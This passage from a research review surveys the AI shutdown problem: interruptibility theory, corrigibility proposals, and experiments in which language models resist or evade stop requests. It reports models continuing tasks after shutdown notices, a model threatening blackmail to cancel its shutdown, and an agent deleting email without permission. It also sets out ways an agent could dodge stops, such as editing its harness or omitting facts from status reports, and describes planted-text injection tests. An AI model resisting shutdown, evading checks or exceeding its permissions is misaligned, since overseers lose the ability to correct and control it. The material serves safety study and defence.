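An agent that never reasons about its off switch can still learn to avoid it. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and whenever the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. This lowers the average reward for the outdoor job to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, though nobody intended to teach it that. The robot violates the requirement in Yudkowsky's *Interruptibility* (2017) that an interrupted agent must not learn to avoid future interruptions.

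Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. When someone presses the button or a digitally signed message arrives, a fixed interruption policy replaces the agent's choice of action. Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if the policy it learns still approaches the best one for a world without interruptions. Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error, has this property because it updates its estimates using the best available next action, even if the agent was made to take a different one. Sarsa, a related method, needs a modification because it learns from the actions the agent took, including any it was forced to take.

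An agent that takes interruptions into account when optimising its reward can have reason to avoid them. In one example, the agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0.9 per step, or follow a route that gives 1 per step but passes through the only state where it can be interrupted. An interruption forces it to take an action with zero reward. Each reward counts half as much as one a step earlier, so staying put is worth 1.8 and the route is worth 2 without interruptions. If interruptions happen at least half the time, the route is worth at most 1.75, so the agent stays put and cannot be interrupted.

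The result for Q-learning assumes a correct reward function and a finite set of situations, each reachable from every other. Interruptions must also leave the agent some chance to explore, and can become certain only in the limit. A language model working on a company's servers does not obviously meet any of these conditions. The proof also covers only what an agent learns from being interrupted, but a capable agent might infer from documentation that a switch exists and plan around it. Orseau and Armstrong respond by proving that even an idealised agent that learns to behave optimally in every deterministic computable environment can be made safely interruptible, though no real computer could run such an agent. The agent then acts as though it will never be interrupted again, so it has no reason to resist interruption, but also no reason to keep a half-finished database change in a state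 where it can safely stop.

### The shutdown theorems and incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved three theorems that explain why so many of these attempts fail. He shows that agents that satisfy some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause a press of the button, even when they have to give something up to do so. More patient agents will give up more now to control the button later.

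One of the conditions is completeness, which means that for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Suppose a coding agent would rather finish a migration well than finish it badly. If it were indifferent between shutdown and a good finish, and also between shutdown and a bad finish, it would have to be indifferent between the good and bad finishes. Since it isn't, it must have a preference between shutdown and at least one of them, which gives it something to gain from influencing the button.

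Thornley proposes giving up completeness. His agent has preferences between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time, but none between outcomes in which it runs for different lengths. This differs from indifference, because adding a small bonus to one outcome doesn't make the agent prefer it. The agent can prefer a good finish to a bad one while having no preference between either of them and an early shutdown. It then has no reason to give anything up to delay shutdown or hasten it.

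The standard objection is that such an agent can be led into a loss step by step. It might swap a good finish for an early shutdown, then swap the shutdown for a bad finish, leaving it worse off than when it started. Thornley answers with a rule that the agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down, which blocks the second swap. The drawback is that the agent's past choices can now decide between outcomes on which it has no preference. It is also unsettled whether training can give a capable model preferences of this kind.

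### Ranking obedience above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes an agent that values obedience most. The agent receives separate scores for deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. It maximises their weighted sum, with weights far enough apart that no gain on the other four can make up for a loss of deference.

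In the off-switch example, where the task value lies between −20 and +20, suppose the weights are 83, 43, 42, 41 and 1. Waiting scores +1 for deference and acting scores −1, which gives waiting an advantage of 2 × 83 = 166. Acting can gain at most 84 over waiting on truthfulness, 41 on low impact and 40 on the task, for a total of 165. Nayebi's condition leaves out the switch score because waiting already earns the maximum there. The agent therefore always waits, even for a human who is wrong every time, which makes waiting worth −6.

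In this design, the agent's obedience no longer depends on the human's competence, but good results still depend on it. Nayebi proves that an agent can meet the single-step conditions for corrigibility and still do net harm. The design is guaranteed to benefit the human only if shutdown itself does no harm on average and the human stops every action whose expected value is negative.

Soares and colleagues had rejected a similar idea, adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button to an ordinary goal. They argue that an agent that still stands to gain from deceiving its programmers will search for methods that the definition of "deception" misses. They compare adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. Nayebi's answer is that the safety scores outrank the task however much is at stake, so a large reward can't outweigh them. That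 leaves the ordinary machine-learning problem of measuring each score accurately. For a language model, he suggests measuring deference by the probability it gives to a token that means stop. But an inaccurate score is the kind of gap that Soares and colleagues had in mind.

Nayebi extends the proof to long runs in which the agent creates sub-agents with the same five values. The chance of a violation then stays below a bound that grows with the errors in the learned scores. But the theorem requires the safety margins, the amounts by which each higher score is guaranteed to outweigh the lower ones, to exceed 2*M*γ/(1 − γ). Here γ is the value of a reward one step ahead relative to the same reward now, and *M* is the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by its largest possible value. The smallest margin is no larger than the fourth weight, and *M* is more than four times that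 weight, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9, which means the agent hardly looks past its next step. Even then, the bound for a ten-step run contains a factor of more than 400 million. As stated, the theorem therefore offers little assurance about an agent that plans hundreds of tool calls ahead.

Nayebi also shows that no general procedure can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate the conditions. This matters if an attacker can rewrite the agent's values. Checking for violations within a fixed number of steps is feasible.

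### Polled flags and renewed credentials

None of these papers analyses a polled flag or an expiring credential, so applying their results to either takes some interpretation. An agent's goals can affect a stop by influencing whether the check runs, whether anyone sends the stop signal, or whether someone renews the agent's permission.

An agent can influence whether the check runs if it can edit the harness, end the watcher process or cut the network connection of a fail-open harness. In the off-switch game, each of these counts as bypassing the human. The agent has reason to leave the check alone if it is unsure about its action and trusts the operator's judgement. An agent that is indifferent to being stopped would not sacrifice anything to disable the check, but it also would not report that the check had lost its connection to the flag. If developers use the flag to stop some training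 runs and score those runs as failures, the agent may learn to avoid whatever came before the stop, as the warehouse robot did. A harness that halts the agent matches Orseau and Armstrong's idea of an imposed interruption, but the scoring must also treat the halt as imposed and not as the agent's failure.

**Whether anyone sends the signal** depends on what the operator knows, much of which may come from the agent. In the web-shop migration, the operator decided to stop after seeing that the parent agent had misread a configuration file. Suppose the parent had left the file out of its status report. The omission would have barely affected the task and made a stop less likely, which is the kind of action that Soares and colleagues' first theorem describes. Moving the check to a service that the agent cannot alter doesn't help, because the service refuses requests only after someone has decided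 to stop the agent. An indifferent agent would gain nothing from the omission. Nayebi's truthfulness score would not discourage it, because that score penalises only false statements. Garber and colleagues' results also suggest that giving the operator somewhat more information will not always make the agent defer more.

**Whether someone renews the permission** plays the same role in Soares and colleagues' model as whether someone presses the stop button, although the agent now needs to cause an event rather than prevent one. If the agent values continued operation more than shutdown, it will accept some loss to make renewal likely, just as it would to make a press unlikely. Cutting the network connection defeats a stop message but hastens the end of a lease. The agent can still mislead the person or program that renews the lease, or obtain a second credential. It can also rush through irreversible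 steps, or hand work to sub-agents with fresh credentials, before the current term runs out.

Credential renewal also weakens the off-switch game's reason for accepting a stop. In the example, a refusal from an operator who errs one time in ten lowers the action's expected value from 1 to about −14, so an agent that shares the operator's goals should be willing to halt. A credential that lapses because of a network outage is no evidence that the operator objects. If the agent can tell that an outage caused the lapse, acting is still worth 1 and stopping is still worth 0. The same is true when a fail-closed harness halts the agent because it cannot read its flag. Uncertainty about human wishes gives the agent no reason to respect these halts, so they have to work without its cooperation.

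## What experiments show about models obeying stop signals

In theory, an agent can have a reason to evade a stop, but experiments are needed to estimate how often a particular language model will do so. Researchers give a model a task, tell it to stop partway through and count the runs in which it continues. They test model-read stops, since only these leave the decision to the model. Failure rates range from zero to more than 90 percent, depending on the model, the task, the wording and the apparent sender.

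### A shutdown notice in a maths test

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, released the first results of their shutdown experiment in May 2025 and described it in a paper that September. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, considers it the most comprehensive study of its kind. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Thirteen models had to solve a list of maths problems, running a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, the model received a notice that its next use of the command would start a shutdown script and deactivate it. The run counted as resistance if the model still managed to answer later questions. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism to finish the problems.

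The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. Telling them in the user's prompt to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2 percent for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 percent of runs when told that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task. Its rate fell to 2 percent when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

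A participant in a one-week project sprint at BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, repeated Palisade's experiment with o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. The prompt asked the model to allow a shutdown even if it had not completed the task. The model resisted shutdown in about 15 percent of 100 runs, compared with 23.4 percent of 1,000 runs in Palisade's experiment. The confidence intervals overlap slightly, so chance may explain the difference. Both experiments put the request in the system prompt, where developers usually write standing rules. Palisade found that the request worked less well there than in the user's message.

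Thorstad doubts that these results show much about catastrophic risk because the task was harmless, one study of one task is weak evidence, and clearer instructions removed most of the resistance. He also attributes the problem largely to Grok 4, which understates how often other models resisted. Both o3 and GPT-5 resisted in about nine out of ten runs until the prompt told them not to, and o4-mini resisted in almost a quarter of Palisade's runs despite that instruction.

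### Why the models carried on

A model might resist shutdown because it values its own survival, because training gave it a strong drive to finish tasks, or because it has two conflicting instructions and no rule for choosing between them. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested these explanations by changing the instructions. According to Thorstad, resistance disappeared in three leading models once the prompt gave shutdown clear priority and explained that they could comply by continuing to request the next problem. BlueDot's participant tried similar wording on o4-mini and found no resistance in 100 runs.

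DeepMind's models also complied when the prompt added that a more capable system would replace them. A model with a strong survival drive should have resisted most in that case. In another variant, the order to shut down came after the model had submitted its answers, so it had no unfinished task to protect, and all three models complied every time.

These variants are evidence against a strong survival drive, but they don't fully distinguish a drive to finish the task from confusion about which instruction takes priority. A confused model should comply once the prompt makes the priority clear. Grok 4 still resisted shutdown 67 percent of the time after such a clarification, which suggests a drive to finish, although Palisade's prompt, unlike DeepMind's, did not explain how to comply. Either way, the results fit the theoretical argument that an agent can have reason to resist shutdown without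 a survival instinct.

An unfinished task doesn't explain every case of a model resisting shutdown. Thorstad recounts an experiment by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) in which Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the system down at 5 p.m. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Most of the models in the study also resorted to blackmail in a version that gave them no explicit goal. The experimenters could not tell how much of this behaviour came from a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning or suspicion of the set-up.

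A model's behavior in a test is weak evidence of its motive. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small model chooses between the words KEEP and STOP. The paper counts KEEP as shutdown avoidance but notes that this choice does not show that the model has a goal of preserving itself.

### Interrupting newer models at work

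*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models on more varied work. They cut recorded agent sessions short, inserted a stop request and asked a model to respond. The recordings came from SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real developers' sessions with coding agents). The researchers planned 63,000 tests, using 50 tasks or sessions from each collection, six wordings of the request, ten cut points and seven models. The harness blocked any task command that a model issued in reply.

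Each shutdown request carried a digital signature. The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it or ask the harness to check the signature before deciding. Biyani and colleagues counted a reply as non-compliant if the model postponed, refused or tried to continue the task. Non-compliant replies made up 0.8 percent of the total on SWE-bench, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 percent on SWE-chat. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any model, 11.7 percent on Terminal-Bench. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3 percent in all three collections.

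Some rates were much higher than the averages. Qwen failed to comply with 18.2 percent of plain "stop now" requests on SWE-chat and 27.5 percent of requests on Terminal-Bench that cited an emergency on the company's live systems.

When models did not comply on the two benchmarks, they usually issued the next command of the task without announcing a refusal. Explicit postponements and refusals made up 17 percent of non-compliant replies on SWE-bench and 29 percent on Terminal-Bench, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would miss most of the failures.

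Doubt about the sender explains some of the failures to comply. On Terminal-Bench, the model called the request suspicious in 38.6 percent of non-compliant replies. Most of these replies came from Qwen, which seldom checked the signature in those cases. But on SWE-chat, 60.8 percent of non-compliant replies came after the harness had confirmed the signature. In one test, Kimi K3 verified a request and then postponed the shutdown because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted".

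Other replies also suggest that models resist stopping because they want to finish the task. When a stop request cited a nearly exhausted budget, Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In all three collections, non-compliance was lowest when the request said that the task had been cancelled. This fits the idea that models resist in order to finish, because a cancelled task leaves nothing to finish. The requests also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

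The reasons models gave are limited evidence of why they didn't comply. More than half of the non-compliant replies on SWE-bench gave no reason. The program that sorted the reasons had no category for self-preservation, so its counts cannot show whether any model mentioned it. Some failures were probably mistakes in using the controls, because in 18.5 percent of the classified failures on SWE-chat, the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing.

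Grok 4.6, a later version of the model that resisted shutdown most in Palisade's experiment, failed to comply in at most 0.4 percent of replies in each collection. This does not establish that xAI fixed the problem, because *ShutdownMod* measures only the reply to a shutdown request, whereas Palisade placed a shutdown mechanism where the model could interfere with it. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent would score as fully compliant if it manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown.

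### Obeying a stop from anyone

An agent can also be too willing to stop. If it obeys any text that looks like a stop order, anyone who can add text to what it reads can end its work. Biyani and colleagues tested this by planting a request in the spreadsheets, code files and database results that an agent reads during Terminal-Bench tasks. The request claimed that a human overseer had ordered an emergency halt. The agent had no way to verify the claim, and the researchers counted stopping as an error.

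Another, smaller test used genuine stop requests without signatures. The table compares it with the signed requests on Terminal-Bench. A failure is any reply that did not register a stop.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no signature check | Planted requests obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
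| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The figures for signed requests are higher than the non-compliance rates because they include replies with neither a valid stop nor any task work. Biyani and colleagues excluded such replies from the non-compliance rate for signed requests but counted every reply without a decision as non-compliant when there was no signature. Their comparison therefore overstates the benefit of the signature check. By their count, removing the check raised Fable 5's failure rate from zero to 23 percent. When both tests are scored the same way, the rate rises from 6.1 to 23 percent. DeepSeek failed to register a stop more often with the check than without it. Some undecided replies might do no harm in practice,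 because many harnesses end the loop when a reply contains no tool call.

Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed almost all genuine requests, but also 26 of the 32 planted ones. Qwen ignored every planted request and nearly half of the genuine unsigned ones. DeepSeek did fairly well on both tests without signatures, so a model can obey genuine requests without being as easy to fool as Gemini. The planted sample is small and used only the overseer wording, which models had also obeyed most readily in the genuine unsigned tests, so other wordings might have fooled them less often.

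A signature on a stop order helps an agent recognise its operator, but in *ShutdownMod* the harness checks the signature. A harness that can verify a stop order can also end the run itself, without leaving the decision to the model. The model's willingness to obey then matters only where the operator does not control the harness.

### Stopping a malicious agent with text

In KILLBENCH, the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, the defender has no such control and tries to exploit an agent's readiness to obey text. The benchmark gives browsing agents 550 harmful requests in eight categories, including harassment, misinformation and the collection of personal data. The defender's text appears on the second web page the agent visits.

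In each run, the agent may refuse before it reaches the text, halt as soon as it encounters the text, halt after doing part of the harmful task, or never halt. The main score is the share of runs with an immediate halt, excluding runs in which the agent had already refused. Without this exclusion, the defender's text would look weak when tested on a model that often refused harmful requests by itself.

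Lee and colleagues compared four kinds of text:

- AutoGuard, a text that a learning procedure selected from 100 candidates, leads the agent to conclude that its task is illegitimate. It scored 47.1 percent on average.
- A handwritten command to halt scored 46.3 percent.
- A legal notice citing computer-misuse and other laws scored 22.6 percent.
- A string of characters that the researchers had optimised against a different model scored 3.7 percent.

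These averages cover thirteen combinations of agent design and model. The best single result was 98.1 percent, for AutoGuard against a Grok-4.3 agent that could also process images. GPT-5.2 averaged 46.2 percent across the four texts and the agent designs, and Gemma4 averaged 8.9 percent. Lee and colleagues ran each combination only once, so small differences, such as that between AutoGuard and the handwritten command, mean little.

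A malicious operator can weaken the defence by changing the agent's instructions. When the system prompt told the agent to ignore halt signals in web pages, AutoGuard's average success rate fell from 56.8 to 16.4 percent and the handwritten command's from 62.9 to 7.7 percent. The operator can also use a model whose safety training has been removed. AutoGuard still stopped such an agent in 39.5 percent of runs, but the legal notice stopped it in only 0.2 percent. An operator might also build an agent that omits the part of each page containing the halt signal from the model's prompt. KILLBENCH does not test this, so real success rates could be lower than its scores.

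The text also stops agents that are doing nothing wrong. On pages without it, an agent using GPT-5.2 completed 78.7 percent of 250 legitimate tasks. That share fell to 22.0 percent with AutoGuard, 1.6 percent with the legal notice and 0.8 percent with the handwritten command. Lee and colleagues suggest using such text only on sensitive pages, such as account settings and payment forms. This limits the disruption, but the text would still stop legitimate agents on those pages along with malicious ones.

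Lee and colleagues describe KILLBENCH as a test of corrigibility, but it tests whether an agent stops on a stranger's command, which is different from accepting correction from its own operator. An agent that halts because of planted text passes KILLBENCH but fails the corresponding test in *ShutdownMod*. AutoGuard leads the model to judge its task illegitimate, so it tests the model's willingness to refuse harmful work more than its obedience to a stop signal.

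### The OpenClaw inbox

A text signal can fail because the model never receives it or because the model reads it and carries on. An incident in February 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell which happened. Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) identifies as Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research", had connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent began deleting messages anyway. Yue repeatedly typed stop commands on her phone, but the agent kept going until she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and ended the program.

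The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, Yue believed that the larger volume of her real inbox had triggered compaction, in which a harness condenses older parts of a long conversation to make room for new text. She thought the agent made the deletions because compaction had removed her order to wait for approval.

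This explains why the agent started deleting without permission, but not why it did not obey the later commands. The commands may have waited in a queue until the current run ended, or the model may have read them and continued. The published facts do not establish that the agent resisted being stopped.

TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says the agent tried to delete them. Both rely on Yue's own report. Ending the program on its host finally stopped the agent, and this did not require the model to remember or read anything. A rule in the harness that blocked every deletion until Yue approved it would also have survived compaction.

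### What low failure rates leave open

If a model fails in none of *n* independent tests, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. The 100 successful runs in BlueDot's replication therefore rule out only rates above about 3 percent. Fable 5 had no non-compliant replies in 3,000 signed tests on Terminal-Bench, which would put the limit at 0.1 percent if the tests were independent, but they came from only 50 tasks. If a model tends to respond to the same task in the same way, the 3,000 tests are closer to 50 independent ones, and the limit is nearly 6 percent. Biyani and colleagues warn that their method can produce an interval of exactly zero, which does not establish that the risk is zero.

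Results from tests of whether models obey stop signals apply only to the conditions tested. In one comparison, Fable 5 obeyed a plain, unsigned order to stop in all 50 SWE-bench tasks, but on Terminal-Bench it failed to obey the same order in 28 percent of replies. Results also don't carry over reliably between models from the same developer. In the same SWE-bench comparison, Anthropic's Opus 5 always obeyed, while its Sonnet 5 failed to obey in 44 percent of tasks.

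Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The average was about 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, but 0.79 for SWE-chat, close to the 0.81 that the same judges gave a reference set of real interactions. The non-compliance rate on SWE-chat was between those on the two benchmarks, so there is no clear sign that the more realistic sessions increased resistance. However, these scores reflect how the transcripts looked to the judges and don't measure whether the tested models recognised a test.

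Small failure rates add up when an operator has to stop many agents. If each of the five sub-agents in the web-shop migration has a 1.4 percent chance of ignoring a stop, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one carries on is about 7 percent. With 1,000 agents and a failure rate of 0.1 percent, it is about 63 percent. Copies of one model may fail together, which makes it less likely that any fail but more likely that many do.

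Repeating a stop request may not help much, because a model that has dismissed the first request as fake, or decided to finish its task before stopping, may well treat the second the same way. If failures were independent, a second request would cut a 3.6 percent failure rate to about 0.1 percent. *ShutdownMod* does not test whether they are, because each trial contains only one stop request.

By the same arithmetic, the harness that stopped all 120 runs in Munirathinam's experiment could still have a failure rate of about 2.5 percent. But engineers can read the code that ends the loop, find the conditions under which it would fail and test each one. They have no comparable way to find every combination of task and wording that would lead a language model to continue after a stop signal.

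## Gates that refuse an action after a stop

A harness can end an agent's loop as designed and still let actions through. Khan tested the stop functions of six agent frameworks, which are software kits for building harnesses. All six let some effects happen after a person or a deadline had halted the work. The tests involved no model, so disobedience cannot explain the results. Khan's remedy is a gate that runs as a separate program.

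### What operators expect

Operators expect no controlled effect while a run is paused for approval or after it is cancelled, and Khan extends the cancellation rule to timeouts. He adds the expectations that a rejected effect never happens and that each effect happens at most once, even if the framework repeats part of the run when it resumes.

The frameworks do not promise this explicitly. Khan infers the expectations from function names and from documentation such as LangGraph's, which refers to pausing "graph execution" rather than just one branch of it. He therefore describes the failures as a mismatch between what operators expect and what they get, and leaves it to the maintainers to decide which ones are bugs.

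### Testing the frameworks without a model

Each test is a small workflow of ordinary functions. Each effect adds one line to a log at its commit point, so the log shows when and how often the effect happened. Khan defined in advance what would count as a failure.

| Framework | Parallel action runs during an approval pause | Effect repeats on resume | Effect lands after cancellation | Effect lands after a timeout |
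|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval before an action | Not tested | Yes | Lands first, then the timeout is reported |

An approval pause may cover only part of a run. Suppose a support agent asks, in a single turn, to issue a refund that needs approval and to email the customer that the money is on its way. The framework handles the two requests in parallel, so it suspends the refund but sends the email while the operator is still deciding. A rejection then comes too late to stop the email. All five frameworks that support approval before an action behaved this way.

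Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval request, to find out which actions still happen during the pause. All 577 actions that ran in parallel with the request, in the same step, happened during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did, nor did any of the 363 that came after the request on its own branch. A parallel action in the same step finishes before the framework returns control to the program that could deliver a decision, so a faster operator could not prevent it.

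Some frameworks repeat effects because of how they resume. Both versions of LangGraph restart the interrupted function from its first line, so a function that charges a card and then asks for approval charges the card again once the approval arrives. LlamaIndex and the Microsoft and OpenAI kits keep the results of completed work and did not repeat the effect.

Whether a cancellation works depends on how the developer wrote the tool. The Python frameworks could interrupt a tool that regularly hands control back, but not one that runs on its own thread until it finishes. When a threaded tool was cancelled, the caller saw that the run was cancelled, but the tool's action still took effect afterwards. In JavaScript, even tools that regularly hand control back kept running after the cancellation.

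Timeouts failed in much the same way, although two of the frameworks have no run timeout, so Khan had to impose a deadline from outside. OpenAI's kit avoids the problem by not allowing its timeout on a tool that it cannot interrupt. Developers learn about the limitation when they build the agent, before anyone relies on the timeout.

Khan also ran the tests on Temporal, the system for long jobs that delivers cancellations through heartbeats. Temporal records finished work, so it did not repeat an effect after a restart. But a parallel effect still happened during the wait for approval, and others happened after a timeout or after a cancellation that the activity could not receive because it sent no heartbeats. These results are consistent with Temporal's documentation. Moving an agent to such a system therefore prevents repeated effects but does not solve the approval problem.

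### How often models trigger the fault

In a framework that runs tool calls in parallel, an approval leak can happen only if the model asks for several actions in one turn. Khan gave models ten tasks, 100 times each, and counted how often they combined an action that would need approval with another call. GPT-4o did so in 14 percent of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent. The rate varied by task, reaching 75 percent for GPT-4o on a clean-up job. Llama 3.3 70B's rate was near zero through one hosting service and 8 percent through another, so the figures depend partly on the software between the model and its user.

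Khan then connected four models to LangGraph and ran the three tasks most likely to cause the fault, 300 runs per model. An action went ahead during the approval pause in 133 runs with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama, 26 with Claude and none with DeepSeek, or 215 of 1,200 runs in total. This happened every time a model combined the calls, but never when the same actions had to pass Khan's gate.

Khan's workflow explains much of this result because it put the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on another. Putting the request before the action on the same branch would have prevented these leaks, as the random workflows show. The 215 leaks are good evidence that the fault occurs with live models, but they are not an estimate of how often approvals fail in ordinary use.

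The fault hardly appeared on more natural tasks. Khan recorded 431 turns in which GPT-4o and Claude called tools on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark by other researchers. The models often looked things up in parallel but usually made changes one at a time. In 71 of those turns, they requested an action that would need approval, and they never combined it with a harmless lookup. GPT-4o requested two or more changes at once in 9 of its 52 turns of this kind, while Claude never did.

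Khan concludes that the everyday gap is severe but rarely triggered as long as models make changes one at a time. The frameworks do not enforce this. On five jobs that combined two independent changes, such as deploying a program and notifying the team, GPT-4o requested both in the same turn in all 500 runs. Such jobs are not unusual, since 45 of τ-bench's 115 retail tasks need at least two changes. Newer models have since replaced those Khan tested and may behave differently.

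Hostile text can also trigger the fault. Khan planted an instruction to issue a refund in a support ticket and ran each of four models 100 times. GPT-4o combined the refund with other calls in 95 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. All 121 of these refunds went through during the approval pause.

Public bug reports confirm that some of the failures also happen outside the laboratory. Khan found thirteen, of which six concern repeated work and two concern runs that continued after being cancelled. The other five describe faults in how LangGraph handles several approval requests at once, but none describes an action that happened while someone was deciding whether to approve. An operator might never notice such an action, or might blame the tool, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that such actions don't happen.

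### How SoundGate admits an action

A framework could prevent the approval leak by making every branch with effects wait for the decision, but it would lose the speed of running them in parallel. If the branches still run in parallel, a component outside that step has to allow or refuse each effect. Developers could build that component into a framework, but Khan puts it in a separate program, SoundGate, so that an operator who uses several frameworks doesn't have to wait for each one to be fixed.

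A short piece of code, the wrapper, surrounds each tool. It submits the action to SoundGate and performs it only if the answer is "release". The submission names the run, gives a key that identifies the action, and states whether the action needs approval:

```
submit(run, key, needs_approval):
    if run is cancelled:                return REFUSED
    if (run, key) is already released:  return REFUSED (duplicate)
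    if (run, key) is rejected:          return REFUSED
    if (run, key) is already held:      return HELD
    if needs_approval:
        hold (run, key)
        return HELD
    record (run, key) as released
    return RELEASE

decide(run, key, approved):
    if run is cancelled:  return REFUSED
    release the held action, or reject it permanently

cancel(run):
    drop everything held for this run
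    refuse everything it submits from now on
```

In the support example, the wrapper submits the refund under a key such as `refund:order-1042`, and SoundGate holds it. If the email also needs approval, SoundGate holds that too, even though the framework has suspended only the refund. If the operator rejects either action, any later attempt under that action's key fails. If the operator approves the refund and the framework then repeats the step, SoundGate recognises the key and refuses the second refund. If the operator cancels the whole run, SoundGate drops whatever it is holding and refuses any late submission from a thread that is still running.

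A hold suspends one action while the rest of the agent keeps running. Other branches can continue reading and planning, though the pending decision may make their information out of date. Any controlled action they propose must also pass the gate.

This protection depends on the keys. SoundGate cannot recognise a repeat if the wrapper generates a new key for every attempt, and it refuses the second of two different refunds if they share a key. The guarantee is also "at most once", not "exactly once". If the harness crashes after the release but before it sends the refund, SoundGate treats the retry as a duplicate, and the customer gets nothing until someone notices.

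A short gap remains between the release of an action and its effect. If the operator cancels after SoundGate has released an email but before the wrapper sends it, the email still goes out. Zhan and colleagues narrow this gap in their own system, where the gate calls the device directly. The gate makes its final check while holding a lock that stop commands must also acquire, so a stop cannot take effect between the check and the record that commits the action.

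If the wrapper cannot reach SoundGate, the action is blocked. When Khan killed SoundGate in the middle of a run and restarted it from its log on disk, it still refused duplicates and actions from cancelled runs. Held actions are lost in a restart, so the harness has to submit them again. An unanswered request stays on hold indefinitely unless the operator adds a timer that rejects it. Each decision carries a code computed with a secret key, so a program that can reach the gate cannot forge an approval without the key, though anyone who steals the key can approve any action.

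Holding an action is harder if the agent needs its result to continue. *Kairos* (2026), a later gate design, keeps file changes in a copy that only the agent can see until the gate allows or refuses them. This does not work for fetching a web page, because the agent needs the real response, so the gate has to decide before the request is sent. If the gate refuses a held action, it must notify the agent, which would otherwise continue as if the action had taken place.

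### What the gate costs

Khan repeated the failed tests on each of the six frameworks with SoundGate in place, and the gate blocked every unwanted effect. The wrapper takes 22 lines in Python and 42 in JavaScript, but finding every tool that needs one is more work than writing it.

To see whether the gate disrupts ordinary work, Khan ran 20 retail episodes from τ-bench with it and 20 without, approving every change automatically. SoundGate released all 20 changes that the agent submitted. Releasing a change took a median of 1.1 milliseconds and at most 3.3, in episodes that lasted about 37 seconds. Outcomes with and without the gate differed in eight episodes, and the run with the gate did better in three of those. Khan attributes the differences to randomness in the models, since the gate refused nothing, but 20 episodes are too few to measure a small effect on success.

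In a separate load test, SoundGate took about 7 to 11 milliseconds to admit an action when it wrote its decisions to disk before answering, which it must do to survive a crash. Both delays are negligible compared with the seconds or minutes a person needs to approve an action.

### What was formally verified

Formal verification uses mathematics or exhaustive search to check a design in every case, where a test checks only some. Khan applied it to a model of SoundGate's admission rules in three stages:

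- A tool called Verus proved the rules for requests handled one after another.
- A second tool, TLC, searched every possible order of simultaneous requests for up to four runs with three actions each, about 75 million states in all.
- A third, TLAPS, extended the proof to any number of runs and actions.

These results concern the model, and most of the evidence that the program matches it comes from testing. Khan fed both the same 12 million random operations and found no difference. A tool called Loom also checked the program's code by trying every way two threads could interleave in three small scenarios.

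The work uncovered two faults, both of which Khan fixed. In the first, an early version could release an action twice if a program resubmitted the action while it was on hold and marked it as needing no approval. The second let a late rejection contradict a release that had already happened.

The proofs do not cover the network code, the operating system or the wrappers. They also do not guarantee that anyone will decide on a held action. Most importantly, they assume that every controlled action reaches the gate.

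### Complete mediation

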